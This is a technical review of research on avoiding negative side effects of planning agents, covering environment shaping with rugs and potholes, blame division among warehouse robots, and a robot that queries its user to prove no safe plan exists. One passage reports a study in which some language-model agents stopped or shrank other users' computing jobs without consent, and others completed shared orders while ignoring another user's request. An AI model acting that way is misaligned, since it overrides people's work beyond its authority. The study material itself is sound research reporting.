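The assumption in step 4 can be wrong. If the designer puts a barrier in front of one rug, the agent may find a new route across another. The designer learns this only when the agent replans, so every change is provisional until then. (Saisubramanian and colleagues show that the exchange is formally a game with incomplete information, since each side responds as well as it can to what it sees of the other.) Each trial also starts from the original room, so changes never accumulate. If removing the rug helps only when the table is moved too, the list must include both changes as a single entry.

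A long list of changes could require many rounds of replanning, so the designer can set a limit on its length and shorten it in advance. The designer finds two changes that would produce nearly the same room, drops the more expensive one, and repeats this until the list is within the limit.

Unlike the 2022 learning method, shaping can also deal with harm that builds up over a run, because the designer looks at whole runs.

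### One delivery or ten

This example illustrates the utility using the penalties from the 2022 box-pushing experiment, which are 5 for each push over a rug, 0.2 per cell for a protective sheet, and 0.4 per cell for removing a rug. The room is invented rather than taken from the experiment. It measures 15 by 15 cells, and a rug covers all 225 of them. Assuming the robot never slips, it needs 14 pushes to move a box straight across the room, so every delivery causes harm of 70.

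| Change | Cost | Utility for one delivery | Utility for ten deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover the whole rug with a sheet | 45 | 25 | 655 |
| Remove the rug | 90 | −20 | 610 |
| Cover only the robot's row with a sheet | 3 | 67 | 697 |

All three changes remove all of the harm. For a single delivery, though, removing the rug takes more effort than preventing the dirt is worth. If removal were the only change on the list, the loop would stop and the robot would dirty the rug. Over ten deliveries, removal is well worth it. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore let the designer spread the effort of a change over all the runs that benefit from it.

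The calculation requires the user to measure dirt and effort in the same units. Shaping thus brings back, on the designer's side, the exchange rate that the lexicographic ranking avoided. In the experiment, one dirty cell counts as much as laying sheet over 25 cells, which makes the effort of shaping seem small. A family that had to live with plastic sheeting in the sitting room might count each covered cell as much worse. The formula includes only the effort of applying the change, so it leaves out the inconvenience of living with it unless the designer adds it.

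### Four properties of a change

Saisubramanian and colleagues define four properties that a change to the room can have.

- A change is *admissible* if the agent can still complete its task within its slack and causes no more harm than before.
- It is *proper* if it is admissible and brings the harm within the designer's tolerance.
- It is *robust* if every policy that completes the task within the slack keeps the harm within that tolerance.
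- It is *policy-preserving* if the agent's original policy stays the same.

The loop rejects any change that stops the agent from finishing its task in time, and keeps the least harmful of the remaining rooms. Its result is therefore guaranteed to be admissible, but it may not be proper, because some harm may be residual.

Robustness matters when the designer can't be sure which route the agent will take. In the 15 by 15 room, covering one row is robust as long as the slack is zero, because the straight route is the only one with 14 moves. With a slack of two moves, the robot could step out of its row and back, dirtying the uncovered rug, and still count as doing its job. Covering or removing the whole rug is robust whatever the slack.

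The fourth property has a short proof. The agent computes its policy from the features its model records, which in the box-pushing experiment don't include rugs. If the designer changes only things outside that model, such as the rug, the planner receives the same input and does the same calculation. As long as it also breaks ties the same way each time, it must arrive at the same policy. The robot therefore needs no slack, and nobody has to test a new policy before the robot goes back to work.

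The proof shows that the robot's policy stays the same, but not that the policy's consequences will be good. Spreading a second rug in the robot's path would also preserve the policy but cause harm, so the utility calculation has to rule it out. The proof also assumes that the robot's model of movement stays accurate. If the protective sheet bunches up under the wheels, the robot will still follow its old policy but may not get the box across.

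A robot that doesn't record the surface type is poorly equipped to learn to avoid rugs, as the previous section described, but the same gap makes removing a rug simple, because the robot's policy doesn't depend on where the rugs are. If a designer adds the surface type and the robot learns to go round rugs, moving one can send it somewhere new. Blocking off an area changes the policy of either robot, since both need to know where they can drive. In the box-pushing experiment, this was the only kind of change that did not preserve the policy.

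### The box-pushing experiment

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested shaping on a 15 by 15 grid with rugs and vases, where harm was avoidable on some floors and unavoidable on others. The designer, a program in these tests, could choose from 24 changes. Besides sheets, removal and barriers, it could move a vase to a corner at a cost of 1. Both the slack and the tolerance were zero, so the robot had to do its task as well as before and the designer would accept no harm.

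After seeing at most five sample runs, the designer found a policy-preserving change that removed all of the harm. A designer who considered only three varied candidates did about as well as one with the full list. On floors with avoidable harm, the number of changes the designer had to test was:

| Sample runs seen | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes tested, full list | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
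| Changes tested, three candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The shorter list halved the number of tests in every case except the smallest. Larger samples led to more testing, probably because the robot sometimes slides, so a larger sample includes more unusual runs with harm that the first change doesn't prevent.

The researchers compared shaping with the earlier learning robot, which had zero slack and no record of rugs. That robot had not reduced the harm after 500 pieces of feedback. It disabled every action a person rejected and planned again, but if the new plan exceeded the slack, it ignored the feedback and returned to its original policy.

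The learning robot failed both on floors where harm was avoidable and on floors where it wasn't, so avoidability can't explain why learning failed and shaping succeeded. The lack of slack and the missing surface type handicapped the robot on both kinds of floor. The rule about disabling actions adds a third handicap where every route does harm, because once the robot has disabled enough actions, no route is left and it discards the feedback. The learner from the 2020 tests would have kept going and picked the least harmful route.

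Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe the comparison with a slack of 25 percent of the optimal cost, and they also conclude in favour of shaping. The larger slack removes only one of the handicaps, since the robot's state representation was as limited as before. A fair test would give a learner the surface type, graded penalties and a reasonable slack, compare it with the designer on the same floors where side effects are unavoidable, and count the human effort on both sides. By definition, such a learner would still cause some harm on these floors. The test would show how much, and therefore whether preventing it is worth the effort of changing the room.

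### The two remedies side by side

Saisubramanian and colleagues summarise the differences between the two approaches in a table, given here in slightly plainer words:

| | Learning from feedback | Environment shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's state representation | Must be rich enough to learn about the side effect | Makes no difference |
| Change to the agent's model | Adds a penalty function | None |
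| What the person does | Gives immediate feedback | Reconfigures the environment |
| What performance depends on | Biases in how the agent collects feedback | How well the designer can predict the agent's policy from sample runs |
| Environment | Makes no difference | The user must be able to change it, and a file must describe it |
| Unavoidable side effects | Cannot be eliminated | Can be eliminated |

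Two of these entries need qualification. The state representation doesn't affect whether shaping can work, but it does determine which changes preserve the agent's policy. The last entry holds only if the list contains a suitable change.

The table also treats the person's two roles as separate, but a recent method combines them. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a person teaches a robot arm by moving the objects around it. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. People usually correct such a robot by pushing the arm itself, which is ambiguous. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path, so the robot can't tell which of these changes the person wanted. If the motion stays fixed and the person moves only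 the laptop, the laptop must be the reason for the correction.

In one test, the laptop that mattered stood next to an irrelevant cup. None of the models learned from pushes on the arm that the laptop was the problem. One model, which uses the arm's position relative to each object, learned a rule close to the true one from edits to the scene. Two others also learned from the edits but marked too wide an area as off limits. An older method, whose inputs contained too little information about the scene, still couldn't connect the harm with the laptop. The researchers generated all the edits themselves, so it is not yet known how well ordinary users would do.

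An edit of this kind serves a different purpose from shaping, which teaches the robot a lesson it can apply in the next room. A robot that pushes a box over a sheet has learned nothing, and will dirty the rug again once somebody removes the sheet. But when the rug covers the whole floor, even a clear lesson doesn't help. Only the edit would keep the rug clean, and only if the person also made it in the real room.

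### What shaping asks of people

Shaping relies heavily on the designer, who has to watch the agent, predict what it will do from a handful of runs and have control over the room. Some changes take particular skills, but the method assumes the designer can make every change on the list. Surveys suggest that users are generally willing to make minor changes, but a long list, or changes with many steps, can take a lot of their time. A smaller budget saves time but may miss the best change. The agent also has to plan again for every change the designer tries, which is slow if its model is large. Policy-preserving changes would avoid the replanning, but the designer can't be certain which changes those are without knowing what the agent's model contains.

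Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, object to the amount of human work involved, so they choose the changes automatically. Their method needs a model of what the person believes the robot can do. In their example, a person asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose, the lamps shatter and the greenhouse catches fire. The method counts the facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot produces. Since the person could expect any of several plans and the robot could follow any of several, it calculates the smallest and largest difference over all pairs of plans.

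It then looks for the smallest set of changes that brings the smallest difference to zero and the largest within a chosen limit, trying single changes first, then pairs and so on. The first condition resembles avoidability, because it requires at least one of the robot's plans to end as the person expects. The second resembles robustness, because it covers every plan the robot might choose, but it can be stricter than necessary. Wherever somebody puts the hose, the robot has some plan that involves fetching it, so only removing the hose satisfies the second condition. In practice, moving it to the far end of the greenhouse might be enough to stop the robot from fetching it.

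On standard planning problems, the method was usually four to five times as fast as checking the possible designs one by one. On one block-stacking problem, it took 74 seconds instead of 387. The advantage was smaller on a set of delivery problems, about 33 seconds instead of 50. Someone first has to build or learn a model of the person's beliefs, but after that no person has to take part.

The method also removes surprises, which are not quite the same as harm. If the owner of the wall-to-wall rug knows that the robot will dirty it, the expected and actual states agree, so the method doesn't suggest a sheet. Saisubramanian and colleagues' procedure counts the owner's dislike of dirt directly as a penalty, so it suggests a sheet whether or not the owner expects the dirt.

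Neither method deals well with a room that serves several purposes. Sikes and colleagues outline how to take the average or the worst result over several tasks, but their algorithm handles one task at a time. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent repeats the same task. A permanent change that suits this task may hinder the agent in its next one or cause a new side effect. For example, a barrier that keeps the box off a rug may also block the shortest way to the kitchen. To check this in advance, the designer would need sample runs and a slack for every task the agent will do in that room. Even a temporary change can affect other agents. The sheet that protects the rug from the box may stop a robot vacuum cleaner from reaching the rug.

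## Potholes and warehouse aisles: side effects with many agents

A car that drives fast through a puddle splashes people nearby, and driving fast through a pothole jolts its passengers. The car can avoid both harms by slowing down. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' driving simulations, each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, so the cost of a harmless trip is easy to calculate.

### One car in a hurry

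Suppose the shortest route is 20 cells long and has puddles in four of them, and no equally short route has fewer. Driving fast all the way costs 20 and slowing down at each puddle costs 24, so a trip without splashes needs a slack of 4, or 20 percent. In the simulation, a splash carries a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is near and 5 otherwise. If pedestrians stand at two of the four puddles, a car that has learned these penalties and has a slack of 2 will slow down for those two and splash through the others. With no slack, it can't slow down anywhere. The harm is still avoidable by definition, but it is unavoidable in practice because every policy the user permits causes it.

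This treats slack as a budget for the whole trip. Under the older rule, which applies slack to each state separately, the car would not slow down until the slack reached 20, the cost of the whole trip.

The pothole experiment uses environment shaping on a grid of 25 by 15 cells. Hitting a shallow pothole at speed carries a penalty of 2, and hitting a deep one, which may damage the car, carries a penalty of 5. The car's model contains only its location. The environment designer, in this case a road authority, can fill potholes or lower the speed limit in any of four zones. A lower limit removes the fast move from the car's options, so the car slows down even though its model doesn't include potholes.

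The single-car results used a slack of 25 percent. With the full list of changes, the designer removed all the harm after seeing ten sample runs. A designer who considered only four changes removed only some of it. Learning from feedback failed, which Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute to the car's limited model.

A limit on the whole map would double the cost of every trip, so it is never acceptable for a car with 25 percent slack. A limit on one zone is acceptable if no more than a quarter of the car's route lies inside it, or if there is a short enough detour. Filling potholes needs no slack, since the car drives exactly as before. In the tests, however, the harm depended heavily on the car's slack, which suggests that filling potholes was often too expensive for the benefit of one car.

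### Ten to three hundred cars

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein extended shaping to many cars that share a road network. The cars are identical except for their starting points and destinations, and the designer adds up the harm that a change ω prevents for all K of them:

U(ω) = Σᵢ [H(πᵢ, E) − H(πᵢ, E_ω)] − C(ω), for i = 1 to K

A lower speed limit costs 0.5 for each pothole in the zone, and filling a pothole costs 2. The researchers remark that a lower limit may be the best change on a rarely used road, while on a busy one filling the potholes helps every car. The formula can be checked on a single pothole that every car would otherwise hit once at speed:

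| Cars | Shallow, lower limit | Shallow, filled | Deep, lower limit | Deep, filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 18 | 49.5 | 48 |
| 300 | 599.5 | 598 | 1,499.5 | 1,498 |

The speed limit's utility is always 1.5 higher. Both changes protect every car, so extra traffic adds the same amount to both utilities, and the limit always has the lower cost. Spreading the costs over many trips narrows the gap but never reverses it.

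Traffic does affect whether a change is worth making at all. The designer's cost covers every pothole in a zone, including those no car hits. In a zone with 20 deep potholes, a limit costs 10 and filling them costs 40. If each car hits one of them, the limit is worth its cost with three or more cars, and filling is worth its cost with nine or more.

The formula leaves out the drivers' time. Suppose we penalized the designer by v for each unit of time a car loses. At a single pothole, where each of K cars loses one unit, filling would be better once vK exceeded 1.5. That takes two cars if v = 1 and 151 if v = 0.01. The researchers' remark would then be correct, but somebody would have to decide how heavily to weigh lost time against a bumpy ride.

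In the published method, travel time matters only through slack. Every car has to finish within its own slack, so a single car can rule out a speed limit. If the limit covers one of four equal zones, and starts and destinations are random, about one trip in sixteen begins and ends inside that zone. Most of these trips would take more than 25 percent longer under the limit. The chance that at least one car makes such a trip is about 48 percent with ten cars and practically certain with 300. Heavy traffic therefore favours filling the potholes because the limit becomes unacceptable to at least one car, not because filling has the higher utility.

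The experiments used between 10 and 300 cars with random starts and destinations, each with a slack of 25 percent. Shaping greatly reduced the total harm as the number of cars grew. Feedback sometimes did about as well when there were few cars, but the researchers call it impractical because somebody has to watch and correct each car separately. At the 500 pieces of feedback they allowed per car, 300 cars would need 150,000, while filling a pothole helps all the cars at once. Limiting the designer to four of the eight possible changes saved little time with up to 100 cars, but with 300 it cut the average from 752 seconds to 491.

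The comparison makes learning look somewhat worse than it is. The cars have the same model and drive on the same map, so a penalty learned by one could be copied to all 300. They would still need slack to act on it.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about driving and received 180 valid responses. About 88 percent would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, and 57 percent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. About 92 percent were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. The researchers count this as shaping, but a sensor that changes how the car drives is closer to a change in the agent. The survey therefore gives little evidence about willingness to modify the roads themselves, which is up to the road authority anyway.

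### Robots that are harmless alone

In the pothole example, each car does its own damage, and the total damage is the sum. Other side effects happen only because several agents act at once. For example, the shelf-carrying warehouse robots studied by Rustagi and Saisubramanian can together block a corridor that people need.

Each robot can plan its own deliveries without considering the others, because they don't affect its movements or its task reward. The harm is the only thing that connects them. Planning for all the robots together would account for it, but the number of combinations is enormous. With five actions each, 25 robots have about 3 × 10¹⁷ joint actions in every state. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore split the joint penalty into individual ones:

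1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the penalty these policies cause together. It needs a model of the harm, which designers can supply or people can teach it.
3. If the penalty is above a tolerance, a second component divides it among the robots.
4. The robots plan again separately, each putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

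The third step compares what happened with what would have happened if one robot had done something different while the others stayed the same. The comparison varies only the features that matter for the harm and that this robot controls. In the warehouse, that means asking whether the corridor would still be blocked if the robot were carrying a smaller shelf or none. Write H(s) for the joint penalty in situation s, H_max for the largest possible penalty, and min H(s′) for the smallest penalty robot i could have brought about by itself. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

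bᵢ = ½ [H_max + H(s) − min H(s′)]

blame of robot i = H(s) × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

Suppose a corridor counts as blocked, with a penalty of 10, whenever two or more robots carry shelves in it. Robots A, B and C are all in the corridor. The table compares this formula with two other ways to divide the penalty. The simple difference is how much the penalty would fall if the robot had no shelf. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the robots one at a time and averages each one's effect on the penalty over every possible order.

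| Situation | Simple difference (A, B, C) | Rustagi and Saisubramanian (A, B, C) | Shapley value (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B carry shelves, C is empty | 10, 10, 0 | 4, 4, 2 | 5, 5, 0 |
| All three carry shelves | 0, 0, 0 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |

When all three robots carry shelves, none of them could have cleared the corridor alone, so the simple difference assigns no blame and nothing changes. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula avoids this by assigning some blame to every robot, including robots that did nothing wrong. With two loaded robots in the corridor and 23 empty ones elsewhere, the empty robots would together receive 85 percent of the penalty. The amounts are odd, but the ranking is right, because each loaded robot would still receive twice as much of the penalty as each empty one.

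The Shapley value handles both situations well, but an exact calculation has to consider every subset of robots, or about 34 million subsets for 25 robots. Researchers still use it for smaller groups. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2025) uses it to divide up the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later behaviour, and tests this in a small grid world and a simulator of sepsis treatment.

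### Changing half the robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their method on three simulated tasks: the warehouse, a kitchen where food must stay away from garbage bins, and underwater robots whose chemical samples can damage coral when several carry them past it together. With 25 robots, they updated the policies of the robots assigned the most blame first and varied the share updated from 10 to 100 percent. In the warehouse and underwater tasks, the harm stopped falling once half the robots had new policies, while in the kitchen it fell steadily as more robots were updated.

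New policies can also cause new harm. If every blamed robot switches to the next corridor, they block that one instead, and the original blame values don't account for this. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict blame in situations that hadn't occurred yet. In tests with 10 to 100 robots, half of them updated, the versions with this model left the least harm. Updating all the robots cut the penalty by more than another 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that updating half was enough. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

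Two details weaken these results. In the warehouse and the kitchen, the main rival method, based on the simple difference, did no better than ignoring harm. But the researchers had modified it to compare each robot's behaviour with the worst alternative instead of the best, so it could assign little blame to a robot that could easily have cleared the corridor. The simulated penalty also rises with the logarithm of the number of robots, so each additional robot adds less than the one before. If this applies from the first robot, one robot causes at least half as much harm as two, which doesn't fit the idea that the robots are harmless alone.

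Some harm remained even when every robot had a new policy. The researchers explain that the robots put their tasks strictly first, so they may have no harmless way to do them optimally. The robots are in the same position as the car with zero slack. In the simulated warehouse, a robot can deliver its shelf without using a corridor, so a modest slack might have removed much of the remaining harm.

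### What a group can avoid

A harm may be unavoidable for one agent but avoidable for the group. Suppose robot A needs a corridor for three minutes out of the next ten. Robot B needs it for six, but also waits there between jobs because it is close to the shelves. As long as B's policy is fixed, A will meet B in the corridor and there will be a blockage, whatever A does. If B waits outside instead, the two need nine minutes between them and can take turns. If B needed the corridor for eight minutes, they would need eleven in total, and no joint policy could keep them apart.

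Robot B is part of robot A's environment, so having B wait elsewhere changes A's environment. For someone who controls both robots, the same change is a better policy for the pair. Whether a harm calls for a new policy or a new environment therefore depends on which agents the person trying to prevent it can control.

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) make the same point about avoidability in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, where they test robots that coordinate directly. In one task, robots in adjacent rooms disturb people with noise when they push boxes over certain floors at the same time. Each robot first rules out actions that would set back its own task too much. Neighbouring robots then exchange messages to choose the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected joint penalty.

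With six robots, coordination removed about 60 percent of the harm and used 2.6 percent of the robots' slack on average. Robots that split the penalty equally and learned separately removed around 50 percent and used 9.5 percent of their slack. With seven robots on larger floors, coordination removed 90 percent of the harm and used 36 percent of the slack. Coordination also spread the burden more evenly. In a test with four robots, one used 22 percent of its slack without coordination, while none of the others used more than 4 percent. With coordination, no robot used more than about 7 percent. The method requires each robot to observe its neighbours, and the researchers assumed that people's feedback was free of errors.

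When even a joint plan can't keep the robots apart, the building's layout has to change. *Differentiable Environment-Trajectory Co-Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Navigation* (Gao, Fadini and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that plans the layout and the robots' paths together. It computes the best paths for a given layout, calculates how those paths would shift if an obstacle moved slightly, moves the obstacles in the direction that makes navigation safer, and repeats. In simulated warehouses and traffic, the new layouts made movement safer and more efficient.

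This approach can find arrangements that nobody would have put on a list of possible changes. But it needs an exact model of how the robots plan, whereas the designer in environment shaping needs only sample runs. It also deals with collisions, which the robots already try to avoid, so someone would have to add a further aim, such as keeping a corridor clear for people, to the measure of safety.

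### Agents with different owners

The robots in these experiments cooperate as soon as they know about the harm, but agents that work for different people may not. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents built on generative models that each act rationally by their own aims but together produce unfair or inefficient results. This happens because of the incentives they adapt to, not because any one of them makes a mistake. In such a case, a harmless joint policy can exist even though no agent has a reason to follow its part.

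*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. If the coordinator does better, a better joint policy exists. In one task, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. That harm was clearly avoidable, although the group as a whole usually scored higher in runs where it occurred.

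Another task took place in a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient always displaces someone else. The agents can't avoid this side effect, but they can repair it by rebooking the displaced patient. A run counted as a success only if they fitted in the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5 percent of runs. With stricter instructions about booking, they reached 95.3 percent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3 percent. Saisubramanian and colleagues had earlier raised the related possibility that one agent might reverse another's side effects.

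Instructions helped less when personal assistants placed a shared order or booking. One user would make a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and another user's agent would often complete the order without reading the message. House rules against checking out early helped somewhat, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering platform so that an agent couldn't check out until it had read all its messages. When they reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 percent of the time with this block and 46 percent without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent.

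## A robot that must ask first: proving that no safe plan exists

Most of the agents described so far finish their task even when some harm is unavoidable, and at best keep the damage low. Zhang and colleagues' robot does only what its user has approved. It stops if it can't finish the task on those terms, but it must first establish that no acceptable plan exists.

In their example, a user asks the robot to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. The robot knows three routes:

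| Route | What it changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dirties the carpet |
| 2 | Moves box 1 and opens the far door |
| 3 | Moves box 2 and opens the far door |

The user mentioned only the switch. She may not care about the carpet, or she may care a great deal about what is in the boxes. The robot is new to the building and can't tell, so it has to ask.

### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot's model describes the world by features, such as the robot's position, the state of the carpet and the location of each box. The robot labels each feature as free, locked or unknown. It may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones. Unknown features are those the user has not ruled on, and the robot treats them as locked until she does. A safe plan is a policy that reaches the goal and changes only free features.

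To look for one, the robot solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknown quantities. The unknown quantities here are x(s, a), the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

1. Σₐ x(s′, a) = 1[s′ is the start] + γ Σ x(s, a) T(s, a, s′) for every state s′
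2. Σ x(s, a) ≥ g, summed over the goal states
3. x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

Here r is the reward, T the transition probability and γ the discount factor. The first constraint requires the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, allowing for the discount. The second sets a minimum, g, on how often it reaches the goal, which rules out standing still. The third keeps it out of every state in which it has changed something without permission. In each state, the robot then chooses each action with probability proportional to its x in the solution.

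The third constraint is so strict that it forbids opening a door even if the robot closes it afterwards. On a slippery floor, it also forbids every route with any chance of touching the carpet. Zhang and colleagues note that one can instead cap the expected time the robot spends in unsafe states, much like the thresholds used in safe reinforcement learning.

A linear program solver either finds the best solution or proves that none exists. If the robot's program has a solution, the robot has a safe plan and can start. If not, it solves the program again with every unknown feature treated as free. If there is still no solution, no answer from the user could help, and the robot tells her that it can't reach the goal safely. Otherwise, it needs to ask another question.

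### Routes and blocking sets

The robot uses the two linear programs to decide when to stop asking, and two lists to decide what to ask.

The first list gives the set of features that each candidate route changes. A route is a candidate if it would be the best choice under some combination of answers. To find these routes, the robot plans as if it could change everything, which gives route 1. It then plans with the carpet locked, which gives route 2, then with box 1 locked as well, which gives route 3, and so on. The building also has a third box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because no candidate route changes them. For the switch, the first list is {carpet}, {box 1, far door} and {box 2, far door}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no safe plan exists.

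The second list contains blocking sets. If the user locks every feature in a blocking set, no safe plan is left, but if she frees any one of them and every unknown feature outside the set is free, a safe plan exists. In the example, the blocking sets are {carpet, far door} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. A safe plan exists once every blocking set contains a free feature.

Zhang and colleagues call these irreducible infeasible sets, a term from linear programming. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver*, a software manual, defines one as a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any single constraint is removed. An engineer can often just drop a constraint, but the robot needs the user's permission.

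Applying the definition of avoidability to one side effect at a time can miss groups of side effects that are unavoidable together. A blocking set is a smallest possible group of this kind. For example, the robot can avoid dirtying the carpet by going through the far door, and it can avoid opening the door by crossing the carpet, but no policy avoids both side effects.

The definition of these sets is sound, but the paper's shortcut for computing them is not quite right. It lists every set that shares exactly one feature with each route. Suppose three routes change A and B, B and C, and A and C. Locking any two of the features blocks all three routes, so there are three blocking sets, but each shares two features with one of the routes. The shortcut therefore finds no blocking sets, and the robot would conclude, before asking anything, that it has a safe plan. This error would do no damage,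 because the robot still has to get its plan from the linear program, which would have no solution. The correct condition is that the set shares at least one feature with every route, and that each of its features is the only one it shares with at least one route.

### Four features, 1.7 questions

The order of the questions matters even in a small problem, such as Zhang and colleagues' example with four unknown features. The upper path to the switch changes features 1 and 2, and the lower path changes features 1 and 3. Neither changes feature 4, so the robot can ignore it. The blocking sets are {1} and {2, 3}. The robot believes that feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and that features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

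A simple approach is to pick the path most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature. Both paths have a 0.3 chance of being safe, so the robot might pick the upper one and ask about feature 2. The best approach is to ask about feature 1 first because both paths need it, even though it is less likely to be free.

| First question | Answers | Probability | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
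| Feature 1 | 1 locked | 0.50 | 1 |
| | 1 free, 2 free | 0.30 | 2 |
| | 1 free, 2 locked, then 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 2 free, then 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| | 2 locked, 3 locked | 0.16 | 2 |
| | 2 locked, 3 free, then 1 | 0.24 | 3 |

Starting with feature 1 takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 questions on average. Starting with feature 2 takes 0.6 × 2 + 0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.24. Starting with feature 1 takes fewer questions because a single "no" is enough in half of all cases.

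Finding the best order by checking every possibility is too slow for larger problems, so Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much progress an answer is likely to make. If p is the probability that feature f is free, then:

score(f) = p × (share of blocking sets that contain f) + (1 − p) × (share of routes that change f)

Feature 1 is in one of the two blocking sets and on both routes, so it scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. The robot asks about feature 1, which is the best choice.

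After each answer, the robot updates both lists. If the feature is free, the robot crosses out the blocking sets that contain it and deletes it from the routes. If the feature is locked, the robot crosses out the routes that change it and deletes it from the blocking sets. When no blocking sets remain, the robot has a safe plan. When no routes remain, it has proved that no safe plan exists.

The score can be misleading when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.1. Feature 1 still scores highest, 0.55 against 0.5, but the robot already expects a "yes", and that answer doesn't settle whether a safe plan exists. Asking about feature 1 first takes 2.71 questions on average. Since a safe plan probably doesn't exist, it is quicker to ask about features 2 and 3 first to try to rule out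 both paths, which takes 2.09 questions on average.

A second scoring rule gets this case right. For each of a question's two outcomes, it divides the number of sets left to cross out by the largest number that one question can be expected to cross out. It then weights each result by the probability of that outcome and adds the two. The sum is a rough estimate of how many questions will remain, and the robot picks the question with the lowest sum.

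### How many questions the robot needed

The researchers tested both rules on a simulated 6 by 6 grid with five walls and 10 to 14 carpets, all in random places. For each carpet, the robot had only a probability that the user would let that carpet get dirty. Every result is an average over 200 layouts.

With either rule, the robot asked nearly as few questions as with the best possible order, and fewer than with the simpler methods. It averaged roughly one and a half to three questions, even though it started with ten or more unknown carpets. The second rule came slightly closer to the optimum and took only slightly longer to compute.

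Computing the best order exactly took 41.41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while the two rules took less than about 12 seconds. The exact method considers every way of sorting the relevant features into free, locked and unknown. With 14 features, that is 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million combinations, and each additional feature triples the number.

A second experiment varied how permissive the simulated user was. The robot did well with the blocking sets alone when most carpets were probably free, and with the routes alone when most were probably locked. A simpler method, which asks whichever question most changes the probability that a safe plan exists, had done almost as well in the first experiment but did much worse for some types of user. The two rules stayed close to the optimum throughout.

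On a larger 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, even listing all the routes can take too long, so the robot worked on its lists for five seconds, chose a question from what it had found, and used the linear program to decide when to stop. The second rule again did best. The benchmark here was an imaginary robot that knows all the answers and asks only what it needs to confirm them, because computing the best real order was infeasible.

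These figures depend on simplifying assumptions. The robot assumes that the user's answers are independent, but a user who forbids dirtying one carpet will probably forbid dirtying the next, so a robot that took this into account could often ask fewer questions. The user can also answer only yes or no, and so can't say that one dirty carpet is fine but three are too many.

This approach assumes that the robot has a complete model of what its actions change and lacks only the user's opinion of those changes. If the model leaves out the carpet, the robot can't ask about it, so it will report a safe plan and walk across the carpet. A proof that no safe plan exists still holds if the model leaves out a feature to protect, because protecting more features can't create a safe route. But the proof can fail if the model leaves out a route or an action, such as lifting a box over the carpet.

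### When a safe plan already exists

In the same researchers' earlier paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), the robot already has a safe plan and asks only to find a better one. The building has a fourth route, which goes around all the boxes and changes only the far door. Once the user allows the robot to open that door, it can reach the switch, but slowly. The robot must then decide whether to ask about the boxes too.

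The robot may ask the user only one query, about k features. It has no probabilities, so it judges each query by its worst case, the largest amount by which another query of the same size could have turned out better. It picks the query that minimizes this amount, called the maximum regret. The test grids always had a carpet-free path along two edges, so a safe plan always existed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot may open a door if it closes it before the end. In that version, the robot was better off asking about the carpet than about leaving the door open, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

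The 2018 method needs a safe plan to start from, since regret measures how much better a plan could have been. The 2020 method starts without a safe plan and doesn't account for how good the plan it finds is, so it may stop at a slow one. A robot can use the 2020 method to find a safe plan and then, if the user still has patience, use the 2018 method to improve it.

Unlike the earlier method, the later one can show that harm is unavoidable. The slack test for the box-pushing robot can also do this, but it first needs a list of all harmful actions. The later method may need only two answers from the user. If the user says the robot must not change the carpet or the far door, the robot can prove that no safe plan exists without asking about either box.

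### Stop, or do the least harm

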